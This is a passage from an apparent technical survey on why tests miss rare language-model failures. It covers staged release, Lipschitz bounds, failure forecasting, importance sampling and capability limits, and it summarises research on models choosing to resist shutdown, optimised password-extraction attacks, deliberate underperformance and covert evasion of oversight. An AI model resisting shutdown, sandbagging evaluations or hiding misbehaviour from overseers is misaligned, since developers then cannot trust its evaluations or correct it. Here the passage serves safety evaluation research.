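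Tests are still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can obtain inputs from actual deployment by releasing the model to a few users first. If a service handles ten million uses a day and sends 1% of them to a new model, the model will handle three million in a month. If nobody finds a failure, and any failure would have been noticed, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in a million on the failure rate for those users.

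Staged release can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan used AI models to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that the model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in these conversations as in others. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

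When a system is tested by releasing it, real people bear the consequences of its failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, three million uses will include three failures on average. That rate may be acceptable when a failure is a wrong answer that someone can correct, but not when it is a disaster. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a small release may never produce the situations that arise only when millions of people depend on a system.

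### Medical advice with real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how far test results can be from results with users. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK had to decide what might be wrong and what to do. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group could use any other method, such as a web search.

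When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but users often left out important symptoms or did not act on a correct suggestion. Simulated users did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results.

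In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) round this to a gap of 61 percentage points. They attribute 12 points to how patients word their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of a conversation, and 30 to what people do with the answers.

Only the first 31 points result from inputs that the original test did not cover. The other 30 arise because the test measured a different outcome. A developer could test the model on every message patients will send and still not know whether patients follow its advice. Even Bean and colleagues' study was not a real deployment, because participants worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves. It also used older models. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, so the size of the gap may have changed, but only a study with people could measure the new gap.

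### What would settle the question

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, consider test evidence sufficient for a decision when no two cases with the same evidence call for different actions. They applied this criterion to chemical compounds with results from seven toxicity tests, where the decision depended on an eighth. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on the first seven, 97.9% contained compounds that differed on the eighth. A rule that ran the eighth test whenever the evidence was unclear reduced wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%, but it could decide only 0.66% of compounds without that test.

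By this criterion, the developer's existing tests are enough for a tolerance of 6% but not for one of 0.5%. The lower tolerance requires u to be at most 8.1%, which 37 random tests on the untested kinds would establish with 95% confidence if none failed. If the tested kinds never failed and the tolerance were one in a million, the developer would need about 150,000 such tests.

These calculations require random samples of the untested inputs. For inputs that nobody has thought of, the samples have to come from real use, and the conclusion extends to future use only if the inputs remain similar. Where the outcome depends on people, a trial has to include them and measure what they do. For deployments too dangerous to stage, the developer would need evidence that the model responds to a simulation as it would to the real situation. Harmless tests alone cannot provide that evidence, so the developer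 has to rely on some bridge assumption.

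## Whether a model behaves alike on similar inputs

In the running example, assuming a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 reduced the highest possible failure rate in deployment from 5.095% to 0.2%, but the developer had no evidence for that constant. Researchers have studied the smoothness of neural networks, but much of their work concerns properties other than the one this bound depends on.

The bound requires a language model's failure rates to be gradual, which means that the share of failures, averaged over all inputs of a kind, differs little between similar kinds. Neither smooth scores nor stable answers guarantee this. The model's scores for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) are smooth if a small change in the numerical form of the input changes them only slightly. Its answers are stable if they stay the same after a change that people consider small, such as a typo.

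### Smooth scores, stable answers and gradual failure rates

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying. If the two scores are almost equal, a tiny change in the input can reverse the decision. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, point out that a classifier's decision jumps in this way however smooth its scores are. The constant means little by itself, because dividing every score by 1,000 makes it a thousand times smaller without changing which score is highest. What matters is the constant relative to the lead of the winning score. If L is the constant for the scores and we measure ordinary straight-line distance, the answer cannot change within a radius of

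(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

Brau and colleagues add that such a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that overlooks the word "not" may respond the same way to "delete the files" and "do not delete the files", and its response would then be stable but wrong for one of the two instructions.

Failure rates can also change gradually when answers are unstable. Suppose a model fails on one wording in 1,000, scattered at random through every kind of input. The model succeeds on inputs close to each failure, but all kinds have the same failure rate, so even a constant of zero would be correct. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, can have a similar pattern. They take little computation to find, but according to Brau and colleagues, such changes rarely occur by chance. Adversarial examples therefore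 add little to the failure rate in ordinary use. An attacker who searches for them changes the deployment distribution, and the failure rate may then be far higher.

### Multiplying the bounds of the layers

Researchers usually bound the constant of a network's scores one layer at a time. If one layer can at most double the difference between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. For a network F with layers f₁ to f_K,

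Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f₁) × Lip(f₂) × … × Lip(f_K),

where Lip is the smallest constant that works. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, this is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

The product of the layers' constants can far exceed the true constant, because the layers' worst cases need not happen on the same input. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. Many networks also add each layer's input to its output. If the layer has constant L, the sum has a constant of up to 1 + L, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains, so each layer with a constant of 1 can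 double the bound.

In transformers, the networks behind most language models, attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the effect of changing one token can grow with the size of the numbers that represent the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all numerical inputs. Real text comes from a finite vocabulary, which keeps the numbers bounded. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré) shows that the constant is finite and grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length, so the bound for a text 100 times as long can be ten times as large.

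Better bounds for the individual parts may not help much. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the step that turns scores into probabilities has a constant of at most 0.5. The measured value reached 0.4999 in GPT-2, an early language model, so that bound can hardly be tightened. This suggests that much of the overestimate for the whole network comes from multiplying the parts' bounds together. Computing the network's exact constant would avoid this, but it is too hard for networks of any useful size.

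### Transformers trained with a limit

Developers can instead train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced or removed the components that have no finite constant. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text.

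| Bound on the constant | Training tokens | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

With a bound of 10, the model lost almost half of its accuracy. Matching the ordinary model took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest. The true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bounded model was therefore operating far from the worst case, but this doesn't show how large its true constant is.

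Newhouse and colleagues did better on an easier task. Their three-layer model, with about two million parameters, learned to predict Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 and outperformed a published baseline. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) is a theoretical study of a transformer design with a constant of 1.

There has been more progress with image classifiers, though without attention layers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their best model classified 57.0% of images correctly. For 41.2% of images, its answer was correct and provably could not change within a distance of 36/255. For another model, trained for a distance of 1, these figures were 41.0% and 22.4%.

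Even a distance of 1 is very short. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows every colour value to change by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. These guarantees protect against invisible tampering, but they don't cover an unfamiliar photograph, which is much farther away. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates that cover a comparable distance, so a developer who wants to justify a constant for a language model has to measure the model's behaviour.

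### Small changes of wording

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

This drop may have little to do with wording. If a model has a 3% chance of error on each attempt, independently of the question, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The variants can also differ in their objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary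 easy questions.

The bound depends heavily on whether failures come from randomness or from wording. Suppose one model answers a question correctly half the time under each of two wordings, while another is always right with one wording and always wrong with the other. Both average 50% accuracy. The first model's failure rate is the same under both wordings, which is consistent with a constant of zero, but the second's jumps from 0% to 100%. An evaluator who tries each wording once cannot reliably tell the two models apart.

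*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures randomness by asking each question ten times in the same words, and measures the effect of wording by asking it in 30 ways with random sampling turned off. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in outputs to differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. Without repeated runs, an evaluator could mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

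Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use separate scores for AI agents. If p is the share of repeated runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. The score for robustness to wording is the agent's average success rate on paraphrased tasks divided by its rate on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Across 15 models, the paper reports that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and it identifies consistency as one of the areas that most need work. The robustness score is closer to what the bound needs, because it compares averages. An agent that fails on different tasks after paraphrasing, but on the same number, still scores 1.

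*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much average accuracy falls when the wording changes but the correct answer doesn't. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Extra characters before or after | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
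| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues also estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variation in whether a model's answers are correct. They treat this as an upper limit because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from randomness. The drops in the table are more reliable evidence because randomness largely cancels in an average over many questions. However, reporting the worst change of each type makes these drops somewhat larger.

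The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests are much harder than tasks a model fails 0.1% of the time. More capable models may also be more consistent. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), stronger models gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every rephrasing of a question, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. Still, the table is evidence that small changes in wording can matter.

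### Choosing a distance for text

The simplest distance for text is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It fits these results badly because a few typos usually take fewer edits than a paraphrase, yet for Claude Opus 4.5 the worst typos and similar changes reduced accuracy 17 times as much as the worst paraphrase.

A distance based only on meaning does no better. A question and its misspelt copy mean the same thing, so the distance between them is zero, and the Lipschitz condition requires equal failure rates for any value of the constant L. A real drop of 6.5 points would violate that condition.

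The developer therefore needs a distance that reflects both meaning and form, and has to decide how much each should count. Suppose a misspelt request is 0.05 away from the original. If misspelling raised the failure rate by 6.5 percentage points, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on harder questions, L would have to be at least 1.3. The highest possible failure rate in the running example would then be 1.4%, seven times what it is when L is 0.1.

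Another option is to measure distance between a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from the text. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied these in models with up to four billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The output became less sensitive to each unit of distance, but not enough to offset this growth, so the resulting upper limit on differences in output was too large to be useful. Outputs did become more alike when Liu and Chu forced the representations of two equivalent prompts to coincide at one layer, so the distance does bear on how much outputs differ.

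Measuring this distance with the tested model's own representations is risky because the distance will be too small when the model misses a difference that matters. If adding the word "not" to an instruction barely changes the representation, the developer would measure a distance near zero between two opposite instructions and conclude that their failure rates must be similar, even if the model handles one correctly and fails on the other. Further training can also bring representations closer together without making failures rarer, which would narrow the developer's range without justification. Distances based on human ratings or a different model would avoid this dependence on the tested model, though models trained on similar text may miss the same differences.

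### Randomised smoothing

Developers can also make answers change gradually by adding noise. In randomised smoothing, a classifier runs on many randomly altered copies of an input, and the system returns the most common answer. For images, the alteration is usually random pixel noise. *AdaptDel* (2025) applies the idea to text by deleting words at random.

Suppose each word has a probability q of being deleted, and two texts differ only in r substituted words. With probability q^r, all r of these words disappear, and the remaining text is the same in both cases. The share of copies that produce a particular answer can therefore differ between the two texts by at most

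1 − q^r.

Smoothing makes any classifier, however erratic, behave similarly on similar texts. It creates overlap between texts that had none, because some of their altered copies are the same.

The guarantee covers only a few substitutions. Suppose there are two possible answers and 95% of an input's copies produce the same one. The majority cannot change as long as q^r is above 0.55. If q is 0.5, even one substitution is too many. If q is 0.9, the guarantee covers five substitutions, but the classifier receives only about a tenth of the words. At the same q, the shares could differ by 88 percentage points after 20 substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with similar ones instead of only removing them, but its certificates also cover only a few changed words, and requests of different kinds may differ in dozens.

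Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses 2,000 model runs per input as its baseline. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that it applies to the smoothed system, not to the original classifier, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to release the smoothed system. Majority voting is also hard to apply to free-text answers because they rarely match exactly.

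### Measuring a constant

To support a constant of 0.1, the developer needs failure rates at the distances over which they want to extrapolate. They could first fix the measure of distance, then set aside some testable kinds of input that are about 0.2 away from all the others. The limit on the failure rate for these inputs would again be 2.1%, and about 140 random tests without a failure would confirm it with 95% confidence. Repeating this at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 would show whether the failure rate rises steadily with distance or jumps.

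Each test needs only one run, because the bound concerns average failure rates. Repeated runs and rewordings can help show why a model fails on a kind of input, but they can't replace setting aside whole kinds of input, because a model may handle every paraphrase of a familiar request and still fail on an unfamiliar one.

This approach saves no effort when the tolerance is very strict. If the tolerance is one failure in a million uses, confirming the necessary constant would take about 150,000 tests without a failure. Testing the uncovered inputs directly would take as many, if the developer could sample them.

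The kinds of input set aside should also be missing for the same reason as the untested ones. If the untested inputs are new uses that nobody has thought of, setting aside familiar kinds at random imitates them poorly. The developer could instead use tests from before each past release to predict the failure rate on kinds of input that first appeared after it. If a constant of 0.1 had held through several releases, that would be some reason to rely on it for the next. No such record can exist for situations that are too dangerous to stage and have never occurred in use.

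## Whether rare failures can be forecast from common ones

A model that passes a test may have come close to failing it. Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same request can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful answer once. A developer who records one answer per input would usually miss this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a model comes to failing on each test input. They then use the inputs where it comes closest to predict what will happen on the worst inputs in a much larger deployment.

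### Extending a line through the highest scores

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a particular input shows the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate p by sampling many answers to that input. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from about −2.6 when p is one in a million to 0.37 when p is 50%.

They then rank the test inputs by score. In a test set of 1,000, the highest score stands for roughly the worst input in 1,000, and the tenth highest for roughly the worst in 100. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, they fit the line

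log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer inputs.

Suppose the line gives a score of −2 at one input in 1,000, and the score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the input | Score ψ | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

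The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the score rose by 0.4 per tenfold increase instead, the probability at one in 100,000 would be 3.6%, and if it rose by 0.6, it would be 10.8%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three patterns as the number of draws grows. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is almost a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue only informally that language models should follow this pattern, so their main evidence for it is that the forecasts often work.

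Small probabilities of failure add up, so the worst input is not the only concern. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on each of 100,000 inputs, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, even though no single input looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by drawing scores from the test results and the extended line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

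In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to predict whether models would give out dangerous technical information. For each of 19 topics, another model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it exactly without sampling answers. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

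Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on a test set of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were that close. Of these forecasts, 34% were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

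The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average.

The method did better at predicting how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The inputs differed in the standing instructions that a developer might give the model. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made that choice the more likely one. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with full sampled answers. Their forecasts predicted three-quarters of the cases in which the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment.

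Jones and colleagues needed to know the true answer, so their deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the test sets, whereas a real deployment can be a million times as large. They also drew the test and deployment inputs for each topic from the same source, and they say they did not study differences between the two.

### When the test set misses a kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) set out the forecast's two assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The tail must stay straight over the full range reached in deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures.

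The assumption about kinds of input is an overlap assumption. Suppose one in 10,000 deployment inputs is of a special kind on which the model fails half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such input, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. Using the line from the example above, the developer would forecast a highest failure probability of 6.6%, but the true value is at least 50%. The forecast would be the same whether the model always or never failed on the special kind.

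This is a practical violation of overlap. The violation would be structural if the tests could never include the special kind, as with the untested 5% in the running example. The line would then be the same for every value of u.

Even a slight difference between the test and deployment distributions can ruin a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have very different worst scores in a large enough deployment. If a dangerous kind of input makes up one in a million uses and is absent from the tests, the two distributions are almost identical, but a billion uses would include about a thousand of these inputs.

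### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in the forecast of the highest score into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − missing kinds + remainder.

Rank noise arises because the test set is a random sample. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,001 score, but the highest score usually lies further out than that when rarity is measured on a log scale. The fitted line therefore tends to be too steep and the forecast too high. The size of this effect depends only on the number of scores used, the relative sizes of the test set and deployment, and the scale of the tail. In the example, with a test set of 1,000 and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast at one in 100,000 would be a score of about −0.54 instead of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 18% instead of 6.6%.

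Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly with rarity than a straight line would, and too low if they rise faster. Missing a high-risk kind of input always makes the forecast too low. The remainder is small for some tail shapes, but for others it can be as large as the rank noise.

This helps explain why the method performed differently on different inputs. About two-thirds of the worst-case misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high, as we would expect from rank noise. Schwarzer and Niekum instead used real messages to ChatGPT that a public dataset marks as toxic, and scored the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Rank noise usually makes forecasts too high, so curved tails or missing kinds of input are more likely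 causes. Real messages are probably also more varied than requests that one model wrote from a single set of instructions.

### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum try to change it through training. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

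The first test of this method used a language model whose instructions contained a password it must not reveal. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. On new passwords, training with this method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the error itself about eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher rewards did about as well.

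A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, the squared error fell to about a ninth of its original value, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a score. It made the model much safer and more predictable, partly by pushing all the scores down and closer together. In a follow-up on a harder version of the password task, they discounted the gain from this squeezing, and the main method no longer improved the forecast. A version that changed the model much less still improved the forecast by a factor of more than three.

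This training doesn't remove the need for overlap. The simulated deployments contained the rare attacks and trap-filled grids, so the model was trained on the kinds of input that the small test sets would miss. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the model only on new examples of those kinds. A developer who knows about a rare kind of input might use the method to make small test sets more informative, but the experiments provide no evidence about kinds nobody has thought of.

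### Searching for rare inputs

Evaluators can also look for the rare inputs directly, using importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then correct for this with the same kind of weights as in off-policy evaluation. If an input is 1,000 times as common in that distribution as in deployment, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate leaves out any failing input that the distribution could never produce.

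*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early benchmark for such methods. It used very small language models and random strings of tokens from eight exactly specified distributions. A "failure" occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token, which happened for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton established the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

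However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a real evaluator would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest failures, importance sampling often found no failing input and estimated a rate of zero, so an evaluator could not tell the model from one that never fails.

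Other methods avoid the search by extrapolating from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits the activations from each of n inputs into two parts and recombines them in all n² ways, as if the parts were independent. Parulekar and Liu found that this tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest failures. Their own method moves towards the failure in stages, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but Wu and Hilton's method was better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. Both methods make an assumption about the distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

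These methods cover new inputs, including ones that random testing would almost never draw, but only from a distribution that the evaluator can specify. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, which would turn a structural violation of overlap into a practical one. If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in the wide distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most R times the rate in the wide distribution. But R could be enormous. If R were a million, showing that a model fails at most once in a million uses would require showing that it fails at most once in a trillion inputs from the wide distribution.

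### Rare answers to known inputs

A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a particular input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When they took only the most likely answer, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

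Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method could also reduce the compute needed for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which require an estimate of p for every test input.

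An estimate for one request is weak evidence about others, even when they mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate predictions of the worst case on unseen requests. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in the test set and the other 70% in the deployment set. Since each request had 25 rewordings, the chance that none of them landed in the test set was about one in 7,000. Almost every "unseen" request was therefore a new wording of a request they had already tested. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set would have been a harder and more informative test.

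Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also study one fixed input at a time. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, search the branches that look most likely to become harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because unexplored branches can only add to it, provided the classifier that identifies harmful answers is correct.

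In one example, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 5%. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least four in ten million. Such a lower limit can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of inputs to future work.

| Method | Inputs covered | What it depends on |
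|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | New inputs like the tested ones | A straight tail and a test set that includes the most dangerous kinds |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | New inputs from a distribution the evaluator can specify | A search that finds the failing inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Known inputs, and rewordings of them | An altered model that gives the same kinds of harmful answer |
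| Nazeri and colleagues | One known input | A reliable classifier of harmful answers |

### What would make a forecast trustworthy

Developers could check whether the tail stays straight by extrapolating much further. Someone with millions of recorded conversations could fit a line to 1,000 of them and compare it with the highest scores among a million. A match would not guarantee that the tail stays straight up to a billion, but a bend would be a clear warning against forecasting that far.

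To check for missing kinds of input, evaluators could set aside whole kinds, as they would to measure a Lipschitz constant, and forecast the worst case with those kinds included. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar with the password task. When the test set contained only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment contained the others, the squared error of the original model's forecast became about 4.5 times as large. Training on the same split largely corrected this but required examples from the deployment distribution.

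The most convincing evidence would be a record of forecasts that developers committed to before release and later compared with real use. To be 95% confident that fewer than one forecast in 20 is too low by more than a factor of ten, they would need 59 forecasts without such an error. The forecasts would have to cover different models and behaviours, because 59 forecasts about one model could all fail for the same reason. Even a good record would mostly cover failures that are mild or common enough for developers to count, and the tail might have a different shape for catastrophic failures.

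Without such a record, a high forecast is still a good reason to investigate before release. A low forecast is much weaker evidence of safety, because a developer would also get one if the test set had missed the most dangerous kind of input.

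## Whether evidence other than behaviour can fill the gap

As Liu argues, test results alone cannot support a safety claim about inputs that the tests never reached. A developer might look for other support in what the model can do, how it works internally, or how training shaped it. The developer might also list many theories about what could happen and assume that one of them is true.

### Limits on what a model can do

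A model that cannot carry out a cyberattack won't carry one out on an untested input either. If serious harm requires the model to attempt something difficult, then

P(serious harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

On untested inputs, the probability of an attempt could be anything up to 1. The probability of the outcome is the probability of an attempt times the probability that an attempt succeeds, so it cannot exceed the probability of success. A limit on capability therefore limits the probability of the outcome, much as a limit on losses limits the expected loss in worst-case bounds.

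Evaluators can tell the model to try, so they can estimate its probability of success without finding the inputs that would make it misbehave. The bridge assumption is that the model will never do better in deployment than it did when evaluators tried to elicit its best performance.

A recent assessment of real models relies heavily on this assumption. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited,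 and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was not an independent test of the models.

This kind of support weakens as models improve, and can do so quickly. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, the model must get every step right, and errors on different steps are independent. Suppose also that the model attempts the attack on every input in the untested 5% of deployment.

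| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten | Share of all uses with serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.54% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 4.5% |

When the model gets half of the steps right, its limited capability lowers the cap from the worst case of 5% to 0.005%. At 99% per step, its limited capability provides almost no protection. If the model could notice its mistakes and try again, that protection would disappear at a lower success rate per step.

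METR's reviews of another risk, that models might automate research and development, suggest that the margin is shrinking. In May, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was very unlikely, but added that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence that the model was incapable, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. By November, METR still considered the risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities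 were also getting harder to measure.

A success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt or tools, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around its oversight without leaving evidence. Among the limitations of its report, it lists the possibility that this claim is wrong and that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. Much of the other evidence depends on the same claim, since finding no misbehaviour is reassuring only if the company would have noticed it. If a model became good at hiding misbehaviour, both the behavioural evidence and the capability argument would therefore be weaker.

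Some harms take no skill, so the cap depends on the model's access as well as its ability. A model with permission to change a live database can destroy it by mistake. A model with no connection to a bank account can't make payments on any input, however capable it is, unless it finds a way around that restriction.

### Evidence from inside the model

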